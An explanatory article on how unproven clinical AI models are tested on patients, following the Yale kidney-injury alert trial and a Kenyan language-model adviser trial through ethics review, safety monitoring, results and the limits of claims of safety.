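# Testing an unproven clinical AI model on patients in a randomised trial: oversight, consent, safety monitoring and reporting

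## What is being tested when a model enters live care

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in medical data to produce forecasts, classifications or advice about patients. Developers usually test it on stored records, where the outcomes are already known and errors harm no one. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or whole sites to care with or without the software, then compare patients' outcomes. The software is the treatment being tested, as a new drug would be in a drug trial. Such trials have tested a kidney-injury alert in the Yale hospital system and a language-model adviser in Kenyan clinics. They are hard to oversee because the model affects patients' care before anyone knows whether it helps them.

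Both of those tools are decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or advice and leaves the decision to the clinician. Autonomous AI is software whose output reaches the patient, or triggers an action, without a clinician checking it at the time.

### What goes in and what comes out

A clinical prediction model takes in facts about one patient, such as age, diagnoses, blood results or a scan, and returns a number, usually the probability of an event within a set period, for instance death within six months. Developers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes they know. A hospital then chooses a threshold above which an alert fires or the patient qualifies for a treatment.

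Researchers judge such a model on two properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who had the event scored higher than a patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event.

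A language-model adviser takes in text and returns text. The Kenyan tool, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), sends whatever the clinician types into the patient's electronic record, minus names and other identifiers, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. It returns suggestions on diagnosis and treatment, marked green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for a critical concern. Standing instructions define the model's role and the severity thresholds, and steer it towards Kenyan treatment guidelines. The clinician can take the advice or ignore it. Accuracy is harder to measure for this kind of model because free text has no single right answer to score against. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), evaluators usually write a marking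 scheme and have people, or a second language model, grade the output.

### Three meanings of "unvalidated"

People mean different things when they call a model "unvalidated", and an argument about whether a trial is acceptable can depend on which meaning they intend.

A model may be called unproven because nobody has tried it on data from anywhere but the place that produced it. A model can learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere, so researchers want external validation, a test on patients from other places. Often nobody does this test. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found that over 90% of the models in its field had no external validation.

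Or they may mean that the model has done well elsewhere but has never run at the hospital that is about to use it. Patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and the same review calls for further local testing even of the five models that had performed well in external tests. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) cites, for example, a widely used sepsis model that performed "substantially worse" than its developer had reported and overwhelmed staff with irrelevant alerts. A hospital can check for this problem with a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data but its output is hidden from the staff treating those patients.

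Finally, they may mean that the model's accuracy is well established, at the site and elsewhere, but nobody knows whether using it changes patients' outcomes. A silent trial cannot answer that, because clinicians don't see the model's output and so it cannot affect care. The effect on outcomes is unknown in all the trials at issue; otherwise there would be little reason to randomise anyone. For the purpose of governing a trial, an unvalidated model is therefore one whose effect on patients' outcomes is unknown when the trial starts. How much is known about its accuracy at the site varies from trial to trial, so an approving committee ought to ask about it.

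### Why accuracy does not settle benefit

A more accurate forecast does not necessarily lead to better care. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) explain why in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* by comparing clinical models to drugs. Whether a drug helps, does nothing or kills depends on the dose, the schedule, the disease and the choice of patients. Researchers use early trials to find the range of settings in which the drug is useful, and later trials to test the drug together with those settings. McCradden and colleagues call this combination an "intervention ensemble" and argue that a clinical model is likewise one part of an ensemble.

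They list six elements. The use case states how the system is supposed to produce value. The task and outcome cover what the model does and how its output is used in a decision. Performance thresholds define success relative to the alternatives, and a separate element covers whether performance holds across different groups of patients. The last two elements are the conditions of use, including those in which the tool should be expected to fail, and a plan for monitoring it once it is running.

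McCradden and colleagues use the example of IDx-DR, a system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that reads photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. In a study at ten primary care sites, with non-specialist staff who had four hours' training, it caught 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90% of those without it. This is good evidence of accuracy, but for a patient to keep her sight, a positive result must also lead to a referral, an appointment and a treatment that works. As of 2023, McCradden and colleagues found no study that had followed patients through all of these steps. Accurate detection can also fail to help patients in cancer screening, where software can reliably find abnormalities but many are benign, so patients get anxiety and further tests instead of a longer life.

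A tool's effect depends as much on who uses it as on what follows from its output. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, discuss an experiment in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with AI help. Less experienced doctors tended to accept the software's answer even when it contradicted a diagnosis they felt sure of, and on the whole they benefited considerably. Experienced doctors benefited only marginally. They rarely gave up a confident diagnosis for the software's answer, but when they did, the change tended to be a mistake. The model's effect therefore varied with the user even though its accuracy was the same. Workflow can matter just as much. McCradden and colleagues cite fieldwork on a sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, whose success depended heavily on nurses who pressed care teams to respond to it.

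The ensemble is a conceptual framework, and McCradden and colleagues say they have not tested whether using it improves anything. It still implies that a trial's result applies to the model together with its users, its setting and the treatment available there. A null result therefore does not show that the model is useless everywhere, and a good result may not be repeated in a clinic with no nurse to follow up.

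*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that decision support systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients. In Kenya, too, the notes improved but treatment failures did not fall significantly.

### An accurate forecast that does harm

In most of the failures so far, an accurate forecast did not lead to any benefit. An accurate model can also cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a high predicted chance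 of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a lower predicted chance, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

The paper gives no figures for the example, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among another 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. A model fitted to old records, from when every patient had radiotherapy, correctly forecasts six-month survival of 70% and 40%. The hospital sets its threshold at 50%.

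| | Forecast survival | Survivors, everyone treated | Survivors, model-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (100 patients) | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing (100 patients) | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 patients | | 110 | 90 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die under the new rule than under the old policy, but the model's discrimination improves, with its AUC rising from 0.65 to 0.75. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would therefore consider the change a success. With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of deaths that occurred among patients who had the lower one. These shares are 70 of 110 and 60 of 90 under the old policy, and 70 of 90 and 80 of 110 under the new rule.

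A model can also help patients while its AUC falls. Suppose that nobody had radiotherapy at first, and the hospital then used the model to find patients with a poor forecast and treat them. The number of survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours would rise from 20 to 40. But the AUC would drop from 0.75 to 0.65, and someone might well switch the model off for poor performance.

A check of calibration would detect a change, since the model forecast 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But it would not identify the cause, because sicker patients arriving at the hospital could produce the same gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it enters use has made no difference to outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. A model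 that does change outcomes will therefore lose some calibration, whether it helps or harms.

The proofs assume a deliberately simple set-up, with one two-valued feature and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the theory does not show how often such harm occurs in practice. Simulations in the same paper suggest that it can occur without extreme treatment effects. The pattern is not limited to radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rations ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, by excluding patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Stem-cell transplant recipients fall below that threshold, so they do not receive ECMO and do worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital cannot find out, because it no longer gives them the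 treatment.

### What randomisation adds

Comparing deaths before and after a hospital switches a model on can mislead, because staffing, other policies or the season may also change over those months. Random assignment makes every characteristic patients have at the outset, such as age or severity of illness, statistically independent of the arm they are assigned to. Genin and Grote stress that this allows an unbiased estimate of the average effect. In the radiotherapy example, a trial with 200 such patients in each arm would be expected to find about 110 deaths with the model and 90 without, revealing the problem even if nobody understood tumour growth.

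Randomising individual patients often fails for decision support, because a clinician who has learnt something from the software's advice will still know it when treating control patients. Researchers therefore use cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician or one ward, to the same arm. In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues call this design, with only some caregivers having access to the model, the best experiment for showing that a prediction model is safe to use. Agweyu and colleagues also used this design, randomising clinicians.

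Randomising clinicians rather than patients means a trial needs more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each extra patient adds less information than an unrelated one would. The required sample size is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike they are. With 90 patients per clinician, a ρ of just 0.006 means a trial needs about 50% more patients. Having few clinicians also makes it more likely that the groups will be unbalanced by chance. Genin and Grote worry about trials with, say, three senior and three junior doctors. If those six are split at random into two equal groups, all the seniors will end up in the same group one time in ten.

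Investigators must also choose which outcomes to measure, and those that reflect the software most directly tend to matter less to patients. Deaths matter most, but the *primer on evaluation methods* notes that many things besides the software influence them. Deaths are also rare in most clinics, so a trial may need an enormous number of patients to detect a difference.

### How many models have reached a randomised trial

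Reviewers disagree on how many randomised trials of clinical AI there have been, because they draw the boundaries differently. Han and colleagues' review, the historical baseline, found 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023, of which 70 (81%) reported a favourable result on their main measure. However, over half the trials measured diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many growths a doctor found during a colonoscopy, and 63% ran at a single centre. Han and colleagues also thought that unfavourable trials had probably gone unpublished.

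The newest general count, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), searched up to January 2026 and included 54 trials, fewer than Han's. Of these, 40 were positive, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative. The two reviews used different criteria, so the lower figure doesn't show that trials are becoming less common. It probably undercounts the field, because *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review whose search was updated in April 2026, found 31 trials in that specialty alone, with nearly 1.7 million patients in total. Only 15 of the 54 trials tested prediction or decision support. Their results were uneven and depended on how well the tool fitted into the workflow, much as the ensemble account suggests.

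Trials of generative AI, which includes language models, have multiplied quickly. An earlier review found only five published trials of language models in health care as of late 2024. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 trials by April 2026, though half had 100 participants or fewer. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, counted 84 trials up to June 2026, among 11,628 publications on medical language models. Of the trials that named their model, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updates.

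A success rate of three quarters or more in these counts does not mean that the next model is likely to help patients. The counts mix polyp detectors with chatbots and decision support, many of the successes are in detection, and the failures may be missing.

### The people and terms of oversight

Research ethicists call that uncertainty equipoise. Equipoise exists when there is real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better for patients, and it is the usual justification for assigning patients at random.

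Before a trial starts, an independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve it. The committee weighs the risks and decides what patients must be told. If it judges the study to be of minimal risk, a legal category for research no riskier than daily life or a routine examination, it can consider waiving consent, which would let researchers enrol patients without asking them. Some projects never go to a committee as research because the hospital treats them as quality improvement, a change to its own care that it measures locally.

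Once patients are enrolled, a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), a group of independent experts, may review the results as they accumulate and recommend changing or stopping the trial. The board also reviews serious adverse events, meaning deaths, hospital admissions and comparable harms, whether or not the intervention caused them. Some trials set a stopping boundary in advance, a statistical limit that prompts the board to recommend stopping if the results cross it.

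## Two trials followed from approval to result

The Yale kidney-injury alert and the Kenyan language-model adviser both passed ethics review, and independent boards monitored both trials. Neither tool significantly changed its trial's main outcome. The Kenyan patients signed a consent form, but the Yale patients did not know they were in a trial. The Yale trial also had an unexplained excess of deaths at two of its six hospitals.

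### The Yale alert and its approval

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that it affects about 15% of hospital patients, usually without symptoms, and that staff record fewer than half of cases. Perry Wilson, the Yale kidney specialist who led the ELAIA-1 trial, had found as a trainee that other teams often seemed to call him in too late to change the outcome, and an automatic warning looked like an obvious remedy.

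The alert used a fixed rule rather than a learned model. It fired when creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest value of the previous seven days. Although NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, discussed the alert as an example of artificial intelligence, the software only applied a published definition to blood results, so its accuracy was hardly in doubt. However, nobody knew whether telling doctors about the injury would help their patients.

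When anyone authorised to write orders opened the chart of a patient in the alert group, a box appeared with an alert about the kidney injury. It linked to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans. The researchers kept intravenous fluids off the menu so that it held only low-risk items, and gave staff no advice on treatment. For patients in the usual-care group, the software logged the alert without showing it to anyone.

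Two institutional review boards approved the trial as minimal risk and waived consent. Wilson explains why in an essay for The BMJ, *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials*. The alert only gathered facts already in the record, and asking for consent would have ruined the comparison, because patients assigned to usual care would have learnt of their kidney injury and could have told their doctors.

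Wilson told the medical writer Sue Coons that the debate with the board before approval covered whether an inexperienced intern might react badly to the alert. In the end, the board judged the risk minimal because the alert neither gave doctors new information nor directed them to a specific treatment.

That test covered the content of the message but little of what doctors might do after reading it. Yet the researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a 20% relative fall in bad outcomes, which could only happen if doctors changed their care. A tool that might change care enough to have that effect might also make care worse.

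An external data and safety monitoring board assessed the trial four times, including one formal interim analysis after half the participants had been recruited. None of these assessments separated the results by hospital. The protocol set statistical limits for stopping early, and the hospitals could also end the study on their own authority.

### Extra deaths in two hospitals

Between March 2018 and December 2019 the software randomised 6,030 patients. The main outcome (worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days) occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without. Doctors had noticed the alerts, since they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of the alert group and 34.8% of the usual-care group, and recorded the diagnosis in 70% and 63%. These differences in care were small and, on average, made no difference to patients' outcomes.

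Results differed greatly between hospitals, which the average does not show. Four of the six were teaching hospitals. The following figures for deaths within 14 days are from the counts Wilson and colleagues published.

| | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
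| All six hospitals | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

The combined figures showed no difference in deaths. Separating the hospitals at the interim analysis would not have revealed the problem either, because by Wilson's account the two non-teaching hospitals had not yet enrolled anyone. The researchers discovered it when they examined the final results.

The weight this finding deserves depends partly on which analyses the researchers had planned. Wilson and colleagues added a test for differences between hospitals to the protocol on 4 May 2018, about five weeks after the first patient enrolled and before alerts had started at either of the hospitals where the excess deaths later appeared. For deaths, that planned test gave a borderline result (P = 0.05). The researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data.

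With that division, patients in the non-teaching hospitals were 1.82 times as likely to die if their doctors received alerts. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.22 to 2.72. Adjusting for initial differences between the groups, such as age and severity of illness, reduced the figure to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31). The unadjusted P value was 0.003, meaning that if alerts had no effect on deaths, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a thousand. NephJC therefore judged coincidence unlikely.

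However, the P value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it is calculated as if someone had picked the comparison in advance. There are 31 ways to split six hospitals into two groups, and people who search results for a pattern tend to settle on a striking one. But few of those splits would have had as natural a label as teaching versus non-teaching. Earlier data also give the finding some support. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of kidney-injury patients in the non-teaching hospitals died within 14 days, the same as in the trial's usual-care group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Wilson and colleagues call the result "hypothesis generating" and consider it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. That seems right, because the result could reflect either chance or real harm.

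The team first checked that nobody had swapped the labels of the two groups by mistake. Wilson then expected to find that doctors had given too much intravenous fluid, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. The team also found no explanation in drugs that can damage the kidneys, consultations with kidney specialists, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts competing for attention. The researchers then reviewed every death in the two hospitals by hand. Patients had died of common causes of death in hospital, such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis, and no cause stood out in the alert group.

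Wilson and colleagues could only guess at the cause. The alerts may have distracted doctors from more urgent matters, or pushed them to act when nothing was needed. Larger hospitals may also have had safeguards that smaller ones lacked, such as checks against wrong drug doses. Wilson later told Coons that it was perhaps a mistake to look for a single cause. If the alerts had saved lives, he would have expected them to do so through different changes in different patients, and the same could be true of harm.

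### Minimal risk reconsidered

Wilson and colleagues write in their paper that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". This is stronger than their evidence allows, since they treat the finding on deaths as a hypothesis. In the BMJ essay, Wilson is more careful and says the assumption may not have been accurate in all cases. Either way, the researchers and the boards had relied on an untested belief about alerts. Wilson concluded in the interview with Coons that the risk of a seemingly harmless change "can be hard to know in the absence of data".

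The essay also notes that many American health systems and the UK's National Health Service already used kidney-injury alerts. A hospital can switch one on as part of ordinary care with hardly any oversight, but a researcher who wants to compare patients with and without it needs a waiver, and may lose it if a trial shows signs of harm. Refusing such trials would leave patients exposed to the alerts and prevent anyone from measuring their effects.

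Yale's review board still regarded most alert studies as minimal risk but asked for safeguards. For their next trials, the researchers planned to enrol patients at the teaching hospitals first, with a safety analysis halfway through recruitment. They would move to the non-teaching hospitals only after that analysis, and a second safety analysis would follow there. After each analysis, an external monitoring board would decide whether to continue.

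*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) describes ELAIA-2, in which the researchers used this plan. The new, more specific alert named drugs the patient was taking that might worsen kidney injury and prompted the doctor to consider whether they were needed. The review board again waived consent. The researchers chose safety measures in advance for each type of drug, such as pain scores for patients whose painkillers might be stopped.

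At the interim analysis of 1,980 patients, the main outcome had occurred in 24.7% of the alert group and 26.8% of the usual-care group, and the monitoring board recommended continuing. Although there was no sign of harm, the review board refused to let the trial expand into the non-teaching hospitals, so the researchers recruited all 5,060 patients at the four teaching hospitals. In the final results, doctors stopped at least one of the named drugs within a day for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the usual-care group. The main outcome occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group, a difference that chance could explain. None of the chosen safety measures was significantly worse with the alert.

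The review board had also limited how firmly the alert could recommend stopping a drug, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that stronger wording would have had more effect. A committee can reduce an intervention's possible benefit along with its risk. Keeping the trial out of the non-teaching hospitals spared their patients a possible danger, but it also left open whether the excess deaths would have happened again. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a later systematic review, starts from the premise that the effect of such alerts on deaths was still uncertain.

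### The Kenyan tool before its trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship and work without a doctor beside them. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, puts the load at five or six patients an hour. AI Consult is Penda's language-model adviser, which uses the green, yellow and red signals.

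Penda had used the tool for over a year before the trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda introduced a first version in February 2024, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. This is weak reassurance, because when a check of n cases finds no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or about 3% here.

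In January 2025 Penda replaced this version with one that ran automatically in the background, and gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians until 18 April. Penda treated this as quality improvement. The ethics committee reviewing the accompanying study required no consent beyond the general form Penda's patients sign, because the research did not change the care they would have received during the rollout. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients reported no significant difference in how they felt. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

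Live use also revealed problems that testing had missed. When many clinicians were connected at once, the advice arrived too slowly to be useful, and Penda had to rework the software. Clinicians also ignored many red alerts at first. Those with the tool ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Their share fell to 20% after Penda introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers.

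### Consent and monitoring in Nairobi

The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after that study ended. PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it, and the Gates Foundation funded it. PATH (2025) announced it as a "Phase 3" trial, a term from drug research for a large, late test of whether a treatment works. The trial's aims also included finding out whether the tool can safely support health workers, according to a summary of the protocol, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025).

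The Kenyan ethics committee that had accepted the general form for the earlier study also approved this trial, in which both patients and clinical officers gave written consent. Two counties and the national science commission authorised it, and the medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. Research assistants asked patients for consent before the consultation, whichever arm their clinician was in. They told patients that clinicians would have help from an AI tool, but patients did not know whether their own clinician had it.

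Asking patients for consent was practical in Nairobi, unlike at Yale, because telling them about the tool did not reveal a diagnosis. But it did affect who took part. The researchers excluded people who were too impaired to consent, could not be followed up, or needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. Good or bad advice probably matters most for this last group.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to the tool and 51 to the ordinary record system. Some had presumably just used the tool for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with access to the tool over time made fewer of the mistakes that triggered red alerts, so any who moved to the control arm may have kept better habits and reduced the difference between the arms. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, although the earlier study suggested that coaching mattered.

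The monitoring board had safety reviews scheduled, including one after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning about it. They set no formal rule for stopping early for efficacy, reasoning that the tool advised clinicians and did not manage patients. The Yale alert was also advisory, but its protocol set stopping limits for both benefit and harm.

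A wrong setting in the record system also gave some control-arm clinicians access to the tool. This affected 45 visits before staff corrected it, or 0.4% of the total, which is too few to distort the result much. More often, in 570 visits, patients saw a clinician who had not agreed to take part.

### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 means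 lower odds of failure with the tool.

This can happen when the arms have different proportions of patients from each clinic. Because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, one clinic's patients could fall mostly into one arm. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool arm and 401 in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment failure whatever their clinician does, the arm with more of those patients looks worse.

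An invented example with two clinics shows the effect. At each clinic, the tool reduces the failure rate by a quarter.

| | Failures with tool | Failures without tool |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Overall, patients of clinicians with the tool do slightly worse, but only because three quarters of them attend the higher-risk clinic. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and so shows the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis adjusted for clinic and for individual clinician, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

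The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit. Its interval includes 1, and the researchers' estimate in absolute terms ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Listeners could reasonably have concluded that fewer patients in the tool arm had a treatment failure, when eight more did.

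The tool had a clearer effect on the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Antibiotic and malaria prescribing did not differ detectably.

### How far the word "safe" can be taken

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. The last two groups total 42, or 4.2%. Clinicians could reject the advice, so this is not a count of harmed patients.

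It is less certain how well clinicians can tell good advice from bad. They followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their choice was clinically justified in only 284. Since most of the advice was sound, many of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to act on good advice. Even so, the figure gives little reason to assume that clinicians will reliably catch the tool's mistakes.

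A review of red alerts also cannot show errors the tool missed. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of visits where the tool's final signal on the diagnosis was green.

The trial had 33 serious adverse events: 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Reviewers examined each one and attributed none to the tool. This kind of review may miss harm that comes from many small changes in care and is visible only when the trial arms are compared. In the Yale trial, researchers also reviewed deaths individually and found only ordinary causes, although almost twice as many patients had died in one group as in the other at those two hospitals.

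In Kenya that comparison rested on few events. Among the patients analysed, 14 in the tool arm and 17 in the control arm died or went into hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction in serious events and nearly twice the odds. The reviewers found no harmful events among 4,693 patients. Even if they were right about every case, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,600, or about 250 serious events across Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

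Agweyu and colleagues found no sign of harm from the tool, but the patients in their trial rarely came to serious harm with or without it. Their abstract overstates this result by saying that the tool's assistance "was safe". In the discussion, they accurately warn readers not to take the absence of observed differences "as evidence of safety equivalence", because the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and they had not set out in advance how much extra harm they would need to rule out.

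The stronger wording reached the public through the press release, University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which describes the tool as safe and reports no evidence of harm. In the release, Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, is slightly more guarded, saying that the technology "appears safe" and calling the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

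The researchers considered extending the trial to look for an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it after simulations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients. Mateen has since told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, but he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher who was not involved in the trial, warned in the same report that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight. A worldwide rollout would soon reach more than 139,000 patients, but without a randomly chosen control group it would be hard to tell whether the tool had helped them.

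## Testing before the model can affect anyone

Researchers can learn a good deal about a model before they randomise any patients. They normally test it on stored records first. They may then run it silently on live data, and later let a small number of people use it under supervision. The table compares these tests with the randomised trial that may follow.

| Test | Can the model affect care? | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
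|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | No | How well the model predicts past outcomes | Whether it copes with live data and today's patients |
| Silent trial | No | Accuracy and technical faults at this hospital | What clinicians do with the output |
| Small supervised live study | Yes, with a clinician ready to step in | Whether people can use the tool, and its common or obvious dangers | Rare harms, and whether patients do better than without it |
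| RCT | Yes | The average effect on patients' outcomes | Harms too rare for the trial's size, and effects elsewhere |

Phased testing is standard for drugs, and Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed similar phases for AI. McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, attached ethical duties to three stages. In the first, developers explore stored data under rules on who may use it and for what. The second is a silent trial. The third is clinical evaluation, where the output reaches the people giving care. This stage includes both supervised live studies and randomised trials. It requires equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about whether to use the model. A silent trial helps to show whether that uncertainty exists, because there is none if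 the model cannot tell sick patients from well ones at the hospital concerned.

In *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) praise the silent and clinical stages but worry about the exploratory stage. Private companies fund most development, and American ethics review often does not cover it. Developers may have chosen the training data and decided whom to consult long before a committee sees the model.

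### A silent trial, step by step

Two projects at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto illustrate this kind of testing. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for testing a model that warns of deterioration in the hospital's 42-bed intensive care unit. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a completed test of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery.

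The team first connects the model to the data it would use in practice. Signals from bedside monitors can arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all, and a model that did well on stored data may then make wrong predictions. Tonekaboni and colleagues check the connection by replaying old recordings through the new system and comparing the results with those of an existing version of the software. They also measure how quickly predictions arrive and log every breakdown, because a warning system that is down may miss a crisis.

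Next, the team hides the output from everyone treating the patients. In the kidney study, separate researchers recorded the predictions while the clinic worked as usual. The intensive care plan uses trainee doctors who know the unit but are not responsible for its patients while taking part. At the bedside, a trainee scans a code and rates the patient's risk before seeing the model's prediction, then rates the risk again. The first rating provides an independent opinion to compare with the model's. The change between the two ratings shows how much the prediction influences the trainee, although a trainee with no treatment decision to make may not react as a treating doctor would.

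The team then compares the predictions with what happened. For the kidney model, the team checked whether each infant had surgery, an imperfect measure because surgeons and families differ in when they choose to have an operation. Deterioration is harder to score. The developers trained the intensive care model to predict cardiac arrest, but staff who notice a child getting worse may prevent the arrest, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. The plan therefore uses the trainees' ratings and their notes on what puts a patient at risk. It allows six months, which is enough time to include up to 1,200 patients and some rare events.

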